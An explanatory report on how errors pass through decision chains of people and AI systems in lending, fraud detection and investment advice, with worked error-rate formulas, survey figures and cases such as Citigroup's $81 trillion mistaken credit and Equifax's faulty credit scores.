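# How errors and responsibility pass between people and AI in financial decisions

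## How people and AI share a financial decision

Banks, investment advisers and payment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) in many decisions about other people's money. These decisions commonly have three stages. People supply data about a customer, a payment or a company. An AI system turns the data into a score, a report or a recommendation. A person then decides what to do. In this sequence, called a decision chain, an early mistake can pass through the later stages into the final decision. This is known as error propagation. Someone along the way can also notice and correct the mistake.

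The AI involved in a financial decision may be a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of splits on the data, rather than a chatbot. In 2025 supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that use AI to score borrowers or detect fraud. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks relied mainly on decision trees and used neural networks mostly for fraud. None of the 13 used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to score borrowers.

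### A loan on a mistyped figure

In a constructed example, a shop owner applies to a bank for a loan and writes on the form that the shop's annual revenue is 480,000. A clerk copying the form into the bank's records swaps two digits and enters 840,000. The AI system scores the file and recommends the loan. It would have recommended refusing the loan if the clerk had entered the true figure. A loan officer reads the recommendation, sees nothing odd and approves it. Within a year the shop cannot keep up the repayments.

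The AI system processed the number it had correctly. A revenue of 840,000 is quite possible for a shop, so nobody could tell from the number alone that it was 75% too high for this one. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) states that "poor data inputs will inevitably lead to unreliable results", and only a few of the 13 banks reported applying data management standards effectively in practice.

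Several people had a hand in the loan, or could have had one, and each worked with a different view of it.

| Stage | Person | What the person can see | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Applicant (the shop owner) | The true revenue, but usually not the bank's record of it | The form and the papers that go with it |
| Data | Clerk | The form and the record side by side | The record, before scoring |
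| Data | Data supplier, such as a credit bureau | Its own files on the shop's debts and past payments | Those files, but not the revenue figure |
| AI processing | Model developer | Test data and overall error rates, rarely a single application | The inputs the model uses, any automatic checks on them, the score needed for a recommendation |
| Decision | Reviewer (the loan officer) | The recommendation and whatever else from the file the bank puts on the screen | The decision on this loan |
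| Decision | Senior manager | Totals, such as approvals and missed repayments | Lending rules, staffing, time per file, whether to use the system at all |
| After the decision | Client (the shop owner again) | The outcome, perhaps with a reason | Whether to accept the loan, question it or complain |

A reviewer here is the person who receives the AI's output and makes or approves the decision. In the shop loan, the people best placed to spot the error don't make the decision. The owner knows the true revenue but never sees the 840,000 figure. The clerk sees both numbers, but only for about a minute before moving on to the next form. The loan officer can stop the loan but has to look for a reason to, for example by opening the tax return or telephoning the shop.

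Officers may also have soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into numbers, such as whether the family would help in a bad month. An officer who departs from the AI's recommendation overrides it, and overrides can improve decisions, as they did at a Chinese small-business lender.

The reviewer and the senior manager may also want different things. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) point out that a single actor seldom makes an organisation's decisions alone. Boards set the aims and front-desk staff have to carry them out, often without the information they need. In the example, a manager who wants careful lending and also wants forty files a day from each officer has influenced the shop loan without knowing about it.

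### The same chain outside lending

In investment advice, the client often supplies the data by filling in a questionnaire about income, age and willingness to bear losses. An AI system uses the answers to propose a portfolio. An adviser then decides whether to pass on, change or drop the proposal, and the client decides whether to accept what the adviser recommends. A client who misreads a question about how soon they need the money may receive a recommendation from a trusted adviser that is based on that mistake.

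Fraud detection moves faster. It uses payment records, which mostly arrive without anyone typing them in. At the banks in the ECB workshops, the models work in real time and produce alerts, which expert investigators follow up. An investigator can mistakenly release a fraudulent payment or hold up an honest one.

In financial analysis, the data come from company accounts, news and data vendors. An AI system might extract the figures and draft a summary, an analyst might use the summary in a valuation, and a fund manager may buy or sell based on that valuation. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, lists capital markets research and fraud detection in contact centres among the uses already in live operation. If the AI system misreads 480 million as 840 million in a company's accounts, the analyst is in much the same position as the loan officer, except that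 the original accounts are public and anyone who takes the time can check them.

### Recommending and deciding

In the shop example, the AI only recommends, and no money moves until the officer approves the loan, so the officer has a chance to notice the wrong revenue. If the bank let the system approve loans alone, the loan would be paid out without anyone reviewing the clerk's mistake, and the next person to notice it might be whoever follows up on the missed repayments. Removing the officer would also remove a source of error, because officers sometimes change correct recommendations. Which effect is larger depends on how often officers catch real mistakes and how often they make correct recommendations worse.

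In many systems, software makes some decisions and people make others. A bank may let software approve small loans and send large ones to an officer, or let it block a payment immediately and leave an investigator to lift the block. The ECB's 13 banks roughly followed the first approach, using AI to support human decisions on credit but often automating small retail loans. The balance may be shifting toward AI. *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

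Firms and regulators usually describe the safeguard as a "human in the loop". Here the phrase means that a person must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect, but others use it more loosely. Züger and colleagues note that computer scientists mostly mean a person who helps to train a model. Some banks told the ECB that their human in the loop only explained credit decisions to customers who asked. For fraud detection, some banks counted oversight after the event, such as when a client complains. A bank with either arrangement could truthfully report a human in the loop, but neither would have stopped the shop loan, because nobody has to check the revenue figure before the money goes out.

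Even when a person must approve a decision, they may do so without any real review. Züger and colleagues discuss reviewers who "rubber stamp" what the system recommends, a practice the EU's highest court has been willing to treat as automated decision-making. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in a 2026 post that human review becomes useless once software acts faster than a person can read. That is true of a trade executed in milliseconds, but hardly of a shop loan, where the bank controls the timing.

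### How common these arrangements are

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's news report *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 86% of them used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warned that changes in who responded and what the survey covered limit the comparison.

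A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with some independence. The shares below overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Acting with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
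| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. Even counting plans for the following year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The large trading houses look similar. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

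A person still normally makes the final decision when AI agents are involved, but machines do make some decisions alone. Survey questions about agents may miss conventional scoring models that approve small loans automatically. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked about AI in general in 2024, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). All of these figures are self-reported and count firms or systems. None gives the share of loans, payments or trades that a person actually looked at.

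In the British authorities' 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. By contrast, most of the banks in the ECB workshops had built their credit-scoring models themselves, so an officer there could at least ask a colleague how the model treats revenue. But Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from 13 banks to the whole sector.

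Adoption elsewhere in Europe is about as high as in Britain. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form.

Industry surveys tend to have more dramatic results. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, conducted by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft. All but one used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected autonomous decisions of this kind at scale by 2031. Only 18% had fully working governance processes for their AI. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products to banks, so they stand to gain from findings that demand will grow and that controls are missing. The 76% figure is a forecast about five years ahead, so it does not contradict the British firms' modest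 plans for the next twelve months.

### Trust and reliance

Whether a reviewer helps depends largely on when they go along with the AI. Discussions of this repeatedly use five terms that people often confuse.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output while discounting evidence against it. For example, a loan officer shows this bias if they read a tax return that contradicts the AI's revenue figure, dismiss the discrepancy and follow the AI's recommendation.

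Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, a loan officer may show it by continuing to second-guess a system after one loan it recommended went bad.

Over-reliance means following an AI system more than its reliability warrants and accepting output that should have been questioned. The term describes a person's behavior, whatever the reason for it. For example, an officer who has four minutes per file can over-rely on a system without particularly trusting it.

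Under-reliance means giving an AI's output less weight than it deserves. A bank that under-relies on AI refuses good loans, makes bad loans against sound advice, and spends hours redoing work that was already right.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an AI system and how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Judging reliability in each case is the hard part, because a system that is right about nearly every shop will still be wrong about a shop whose revenue a clerk mistyped.

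### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

When the shop stops paying, someone at the bank will ask who was responsible. "Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and different people may be responsible in different senses.

Causal contribution means helping to bring about an outcome, and it does not imply that anyone behaved badly. If the clerk had typed 480,000, the system would have recommended a refusal and the officer would presumably have followed it. The officer could also have prevented the loan by refusing it. The clerk, the officer and the AI's recommendation therefore all contributed. One could add the developer, who might have built in a comparison between the revenue figure and the tax return.

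Blame is the further judgment that someone behaved badly, and people base it on whatever they happen to know. The shop owner, who has met only the loan officer, may well blame the officer. A colleague who has seen the original form may blame the clerk.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and, where possible, put it right. It can fall on a person who contributed little and did nothing blameworthy, such as the senior manager in charge of lending, who never saw the file. Machado told bankers that "AI does not dilute responsibility", and complained that supervisors keep finding ownership of AI split across IT, data scientists, business lines and control staff, with no clear framework for who is accountable. Staff at such a bank can each describe their own part of the shop loan without anyone having to account for the whole.

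Legal liability is responsibility that a court or an authority can enforce, for example through compensation or a fine. It depends on the duties that local law imposes, and a bank may be liable as a company even if a court finds no individual employee at fault. According to Better Markets, liability is harder to assign when several firms are involved, because the data provider, the developer and the company using the system each control part of what happened.

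Liability can also affect how organisations design the chain. Züger and colleagues discuss the worry that some organisations put a person into an automated process so that there is someone to hold liable. They argue that reviewers should not carry liability unless they have the means to influence the outcome. A loan officer whose screen shows the score but not the tax return has very little ability to influence it.

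## How to calculate whether an error survives the chain

The mistyped revenue figure led to a bad loan because neither the AI system nor the loan officer noticed it. A bank that handles thousands of files can work out how often each one fails. It can then use those rates to estimate how many errors get through and whether the officers' review removes more errors than it creates.

### Ten thousand loan files

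Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, and 4% contain a wrong figure that would lead to the wrong decision. All the rates in this example are invented. The bank's AI system compares the figures with the applicant's documents and has a catch rate of 50%, meaning that it detects and corrects half of the errors that reach it. A loan officer then reviews every file, with a catch rate of 40%. The officer's false-override rate, the share of correct recommendations the officer wrongly changes, is 0.5%.

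- 400 files arrive with an error.
- The AI system corrects 200 of them and misses 200, so 9,800 files are now correct.
- The officer catches 80 of the 200 remaining errors and misses 120.
- The officer wrongly changes 49 of the 9,800 correct files.
- The bank ends up with 169 wrong decisions.

The general formula uses N for the number of files, p for the input error rate, a for the AI's catch rate, d for the reviewer's catch rate and f for the false-override rate:

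Errors left = N[p(1 − a)(1 − d) + (1 − p(1 − a))f]

The first term inside the brackets gives the errors that both the AI system and the officer missed. The second gives the correct files that the officer wrongly changed.

The bank would make 200 wrong decisions without any review, so this officer helps. An officer who caught only 15% of the remaining errors would miss 170 and still turn 49 correct decisions into wrong ones. The total would be 219, so the bank would do better without that review.

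The officer breaks even when they fix as many files as they spoil. This happens when 200 × d = 49, a catch rate of 24.5%. Correct files outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 here, so even a tiny false-override rate spoils many files.

An officer with a low catch rate may be going along with the AI most of the time, and would then also overturn fewer correct recommendations. If the false-override rate falls to 0.1%, the officer introduces about 10 errors and the total is about 180.

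| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Attentive officer | 40% | 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 169 |
| Officer who catches little | 15% | 0.5% | 170 | 49 | 219 |
| Officer who mostly defers | 15% | 0.1% | 170 | 10 | 180 |

The more errors the AI system catches, the fewer false overrides the officer can make before the review does more harm than good. If the system caught 90% of the input errors, only 40 would remain. An officer with a false-override rate of 0.5% would introduce errors into about 50 correct files, so even one who caught all 40 remaining errors would leave the bank with more errors than before the review.

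To use the formula, a bank has to record what its reviewers do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes logging four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Lonkar calculates that a bank would need about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%.

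### Reviewers on either side of break-even

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a similar break-even condition and applies it to seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate both rates for the reviewers. Two of the studies show that the catch rate means little by itself.

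| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians' catch rate | 66% | 42% |
| Clinicians' false-override rate | 20% | 5.5% |
| Catch rate needed to break even | 81% | 15% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists caught a larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they still made the results worse because they overturned a fifth of its correct readings. In four of the seven studies, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's own. But in all seven, the clinicians did better with the AI than without it.

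These were medical images, and some of the AI systems, including the one for knee MRI, were simulated. Errors were also much more common than in the loan example. A loan officer with the endoscopists' false-override rate of 5.5% would introduce errors into 539 of the 9,800 correct files and have only 200 existing errors to fix.

### Why separate catch rates can't simply be multiplied

The formula multiplies the share of errors that the AI misses by the share that the reviewer misses. This is correct only if d is the reviewer's catch rate for errors that the AI has already missed, measured with the AI's recommendation on the screen. If a bank instead tests its officers on a mix of ordinary errors without the AI, its estimate of d will often be too high.

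One reason is that the AI and the officer work from the same file. Suppose that 200 of the 400 input errors are visible because they contradict a document in the file. The other 200 are hidden because they leave almost no trace in it, as when an applicant never mentions a debt. The AI system catches 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones, or 50% overall. Officers tested alone catch 70% and 10%, or 40% overall. Multiplying the overall miss rates of 50% and 60% suggests that 120 of the 400 errors will survive.

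But the AI has already removed most of the visible errors, leaving 20 visible and 180 hidden. With the same skill as before, the officer catches 14 of the visible errors and 18 of the hidden ones, which is 32 out of 200, or 16%. The 168 missed errors and 49 false overrides add up to 217 wrong decisions. Without the review there would be 200, so a review that looked useful in testing does harm in practice.

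*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a similar split in a simulation of American food-assistance payments. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. The AI can't detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because it has nothing to compare it with. If half of all errors were of this kind, only 32% of all errors would get fixed. Both 80% rates are assumptions, and the simulation applies the reviewers' rate equally to easy and hard errors.

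Software engineers encountered this problem before the current wave of AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that separate teams of programmers make correlated mistakes, which Eckhardt and Lee attributed to inputs that are hard for everyone. It also argues that people and AI models should share fewer mistakes, since they learn from different data in different ways. The medical evidence for this is mixed. Before they saw the AI's answer, the endoscopists in the colorectal study were wrong on 48% of the cases that the AI got wrong and 14% of those it got right. For knee MRI the figures were 27% and 23%, so the errors were close to independent.

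The other reason is that the reviewer sees the AI's verdict. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The model had low confidence on these questions, so human judgment should have mattered most there. The order of the steps can matter. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched an image before seeing the computer's cues.

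*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations made up of people and AI agents, represents this kind of deference as the probability that a reviewer copies the earlier decision. The same idea works for the loan officer. If the attentive officer copies the AI on a random half of the files and reviews the rest as usual, the catch rate and the false-override rate both halve, so the review removes a net total of about 15 errors instead of 31. Copying at random makes a good review less useful, but it can't make it harmful. A review becomes harmful when the officer stops catching errors but keeps overturning good recommendations, for example because the screen no longer shows the tax return and the officer still acts on hunches.

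The catch rate also depends on how many errors the reviewer expects. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check figures that another had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested one AI model and no people, but the same logic would apply to a person short of time.

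Lijo also models a reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. As the AI improves, this reviewer checks less, and the share of finished documents that still contain an error stays the same. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it takes up 600 minutes later. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and a better AI leads to fewer errors in the final work only below that level. A bank that buys a better system and assumes its officers will keep checking as before may not get the drop in errors it expects.

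### Errors that the AI adds

The AI system can also introduce errors, by misreading a correct document or scoring a sound file wrongly. Let e be the share of correct files that it makes wrong. The share of files that are wrong when they reach the officer is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)e, which replaces p(1 − a) in both places in the formula.

If e is 1%, the AI system adds errors to 96 of the 9,600 files that arrived correct, and the officer receives 296 errors instead of 200. The attentive officer reduces the total to about 226. The officer who catches 15% still falls just short of break-even, with about 300 errors.

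The AI system corrects 200 files, so it does more harm than good if it spoils more than 200 of the 9,600 correct ones, or about 2.1%. A bank may also need a separate catch rate for the errors the AI introduces. An officer who has the original document can check it to catch a figure that the AI misread, but that check won't reveal a figure that the applicant got wrong.

### A million payments

The loan officer reads every file, so they may catch an error that the AI misses. Fraud investigators usually see only the payments that the AI flags. A fraud that it misses goes through, and the investigators can stop only some of the frauds that it flags.

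In another hypothetical example, a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. That gives 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. The model classifies about 99% of payments correctly, but only about 8% of its 10,890 alerts are for fraudulent payments.

Real fraud is even rarer. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses figures from payment firms across Europe, found that fraud made up about 0.015% of card payments by number and 0.002% to 0.003% of credit transfers. At the card rate, the same model would produce 10,134 alerts, and only 1.3% of them would be fraud.

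This is why a good result on test data can mislead. In the test data for *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), 20% of accounts were suspicious. For a model that found 60% of these and flagged 15% of the innocent accounts, half of the alerts were correct. If only 0.1% of accounts were suspicious and the two rates stayed the same, 0.4% of the alerts would be correct.

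Banks work through alerts in these proportions, at least when they look for money laundering. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, American banks in an industry survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, equal to about 4% of the alerts. The payments network Swift gives a range of 2% to 10%. A filed report is only a suspicion, so the share of alerts that involve a crime is probably lower. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours.

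*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that, of the flagged payments they review, investigators stop 55% of those in which a fraudster has tricked the customer and 85% of those from a hijacked account, and wrongly refuse 3% of honest ones. At these rates, investigators reviewing the 10,890 alerts would stop between 495 and 765 of the original 1,000 frauds and refuse about 300 honest payments.

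### What rare errors do to attention

Those rates probably depend on how often investigators see a real fraud, because people searching for something rare tend to miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect in specialists, who missed cancers in mammograms at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%.

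*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to say they saw one (g = −1.80, a very large effect). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In the formula, both d and f fall, so investigators would miss more fraud but hold up fewer honest payments.

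The effect may be smaller at a bank. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Investigators seldom get such quick feedback. The experiments also had people search images rather than loan files or payment records. But in most of them, the target appeared in 2% to 5% of images, which is similar to the 2% of files reaching the loan officer that are wrong.

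Attention also fades. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) linked missed targets mainly to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that a trained analyst's ability to spot threats among security alerts can start to decline in under 20 minutes.

The volume of alerts also matters. At six minutes each, 10,890 alerts take 1,089 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that real review is possible only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. A team with half the necessary hours must leave half the alerts unread or give each one three minutes, and either choice lowers its catch rate.

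### Counting costs as well as errors

The totals so far treat every wrong decision as equal. Under Lonkar's rule, which includes money, review is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. The attentive officer reduces the chance of a wrong decision from 2% to 1.69%. If each wrong decision costs 20,000, the review is worth up to 62 per file.

But approving a bad loan and refusing a good one rarely cost the same. The officer who catches only 15% of the AI's errors raises the total from 200 to 219. Suppose all the AI's errors are bad loans it recommended, and all the false overrides are good loans the officer refused. The officer then stops 30 bad loans and turns away 49 good customers. If a bad loan costs the bank 20,000 and a lost customer costs it 2,000, the bank saves 600,000 and loses 98,000. The review increases the number of errors but leaves the bank 502,000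 better off, before paying the officer.

If the refusal costs each of the 49 applicants 15,000 in business, they lose 735,000 between them, and the review then costs more than it saves overall. But the officer also kept 30 borrowers from taking loans they could not repay. If avoiding a default is worth more than about 7,800 to each of them, the review again saves more than it costs. The bank's own accounts would include only the first two sums.

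The EBA and ECB found that customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024 and 38% on card payments. A bank that counts only its own losses therefore gains less when its investigators stop a euro of transfer fraud than when they stop a euro of card fraud.

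## Errors in the data people supply

The loan example assumed that 4% of files arrive with a wrong figure that matters, which may be close to the rate for American credit reports. NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites a US Federal Trade Commission study that found errors in the reports of one person in five and serious errors in those of one in 20. The study is more than a decade old, and even a serious error in a credit report won't always change a lender's decision.

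### How wrong facts get in

How easily a bank can catch a wrong fact depends on how it got there.

| What goes wrong | Example | Who could notice later | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyping | A clerk swaps two digits in a shop's revenue | Loan officer, or an automatic check | The application form or tax return |
| Misread document | A clerk enters a withdrawal as a deposit | Loan officer | The original page, including its column headings |
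| Outdated record | A credit report still shows a debt that the owner has repaid | Applicant | A copy of the report and proof of repayment |
| Another person's record | A credit bureau puts a stranger's debt in the file | Applicant | A copy of the report and proof of identity |
| Omitted fact | The applicant leaves out a private loan | Loan officer | Bank statements that show the repayments |
| False statement | The applicant inflates the revenue and alters the tax return to match | Loan officer | Figures directly from the tax office |
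| Staff who gain from an approval | A salesperson on commission raises the revenue until the file passes | Senior manager or auditor | Many of the salesperson's files and a log of changes |

A bank can catch a typing mistake by comparing the record with the applicant's documents, because the tax return still has the right figure. If the applicant has altered the tax return too, this comparison won't reveal the error, and the bank needs evidence from someone the applicant doesn't control.

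A salesperson's false figures may be impossible to spot one file at a time. Suppose a bank's system recommends loans to shops with revenue above 500,000. One salesperson's last 100 files include 30 with revenue between 500,000 and 510,000, while colleagues have about five such files each. Each of the 30 looks ordinary to the officer who reads it, but a manager who compares salespeople would have good reason to investigate those files.

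Deliberate errors tend to do more damage than accidental ones. A clerk's typing mistakes overstate revenue about as often as they understate it, but people who want a loan approved only have a reason to overstate it.

### Citigroup's 81 trillion dollars

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 after an employee filled in a screen by hand. Modern AI did not cause the error.

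*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes how the error happened. A sanctions filter had stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citigroup quickly cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete.

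A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the credit went through, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee may have been no more careful than the second. The second checked the transaction itself, while the third looked at balances, where the mistake had left a separate trace.

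The amount was more than one and a half times the market value of all the companies in the S&P 500 share index, according to Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. Citigroup told Lake that a payment of that size could not have gone out because other controls would have stopped it. This is plausible, since even a crude upper limit would block $81 trillion. Such a limit would not have caught the shop's mistyped revenue, though, and in 2020 the bank did send $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to pay $7.8 million in interest.

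Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Former regulators and risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses this large were unusual. Banks don't have to report them, so there are no comprehensive public figures to compare with Citigroup's.

### What a score hides

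The second official at Citigroup could check the wrong number, but a reviewer may never see a wrong number that software has already turned into a score.

International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a credit model can reduce twelve months of account activity to a few variables, such as average income, how much it fluctuates and how often the account is overdrawn. Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 a month and moves 1,000 a month from savings into the account. If the applicant reports both as income, the average is 4,000 and the fluctuation is zero. The bank statement shows that the extra 1,000 comes from savings, which can't be seen from the average and fluctuation alone.

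The model then combines these variables with others into a single score. Many combinations of inputs produce the same score, so an officer can't work backwards from it to find a wrong input. The score also doesn't show whether the bank checked any of the inputs. On a paper form, an officer may notice a blank box or a crossed-out figure and ask about it. A written report that gives the applicant "a stable monthly income of 4,000" has no such mark, and it reads as though someone had confirmed the figure.

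Lonkar recommends storing the text exactly as it appears on the page, separately from the value software derives from it. For example, a bank would keep "1.250,00 EUR", written in the continental European style, alongside the converted amount of 1,250 euros. A reviewer could then check the conversion, whether a clerk or an AI system made it. This helps only with errors made after someone wrote the document, so it would not reveal that an applicant lied on the form.

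### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Equifax is one of the three big American credit bureaus, which keep records of people's debts and sell reports and scores to lenders. For about three weeks in 2022, it sent out wrong scores. The fault was in ordinary software at Equifax, not modern AI, but the lenders received the wrong scores as input data.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, found in its *Consent Order* (January 2025) that Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one, including those that checked whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Scoring models used the incorrect results and produced wrong scores. The CFPB also found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax agreed to the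 order without admitting or denying the findings.

The number of people affected depends on which errors are counted. A legal settlement covers about 4 million people for whom Equifax reported a score, or a fact used to calculate one, with any error. More than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* reports that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, apparently in either direction. If so, many people may have had scores at least 25 points too high, and they had little reason to complain.

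The effect on lenders' decisions is less certain. A U.S. Senate letter (2022) from three members of Congress cites a Wall Street Journal report that one big bank had received wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average error of 8 points. An error that small matters mainly near a cutoff. If a lender requires a score of 660, it will refuse an applicant whose score is reported as 657 instead of 665, but an applicant reported at 712 instead of 720 may notice no difference.

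The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) states more definitely that the wrong scores led lenders and insurers to overcharge for some loans and policies. About 51,000 people who applied for a loan or insurance in that state had a negative shift in their scores. Equifax says a shift does not necessarily mean a worse decision. That is true of any one applicant, but it is hard to believe that none of these applicants received a worse decision.

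A loan officer had almost no chance of noticing, because a wrong score of 657 looks just like a correct one. Applicants could not see the problem either because, according to Equifax, the error did not affect the credit reports that people can look up. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, explains that Equifax measured the damage by recalculating the scores without the error and comparing the two versions. A lender that had kept only the scores could not have made this comparison.

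### Past decisions as training data

A wrong figure can affect later loan decisions because credit models compare new applicants with past borrowers whose repayment or default is known. When the shop from the first example defaults, the bank's records show a shop with revenue of 840,000 that failed to repay. One such record has little effect, but if clerks often make the same mistake, a model trained on those records will treat high-revenue shops as riskier than they are.

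A model can also repeat old human judgments. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict what its loan officers would decide, and those officers used to refuse taxi drivers out of prejudice. The model will recommend refusing taxi drivers. If the bank tests it against the officers' past decisions, those recommendations will count as correct.

The bank could train the model on repayment instead, but it only observes repayment by people it lent to. Suppose 200 taxi drivers applied, and 8% of them would have defaulted. The officers refused 190. Two of the ten who got loans defaulted, so the recorded default rate is 20%. Even if the officers had picked the ten at random, there would have been about a 19% chance of two or more defaults. The model recommends refusing taxi drivers, so the bank stops lending to them and gets no new repayment data that could correct the figure.

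Missing outcomes can also make a group look too safe. Suppose 500 people with no credit history apply for loans. The officers make phone calls and approve the 100 applicants they have reason to trust, and five of those default. Of the other 400, 80 (20%) would have defaulted. Nobody entered the officers' reasons in the database, so the model's data show only a 5% default rate for borrowers with no credit history. If the bank lets the model approve the next 500 such applicants, it will expect 25 defaults and get about 85.

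To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a bank can lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses. It can also check whether they repaid loans from other lenders, though the people another lender accepted were probably safer than the rest. Or it can estimate the missing outcomes statistically, which lenders call reject inference. The estimate depends on an assumption about how refused applicants differ from accepted ones, which the bank can't test without outcomes for some of the people it refused.

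### Correcting a record

When an American lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days, according to the CFPB's *What can I do if my credit application was denied*. The applicant can then dispute the accuracy or completeness of any item in the file. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete any item that it finds wrong or incomplete or can't verify.

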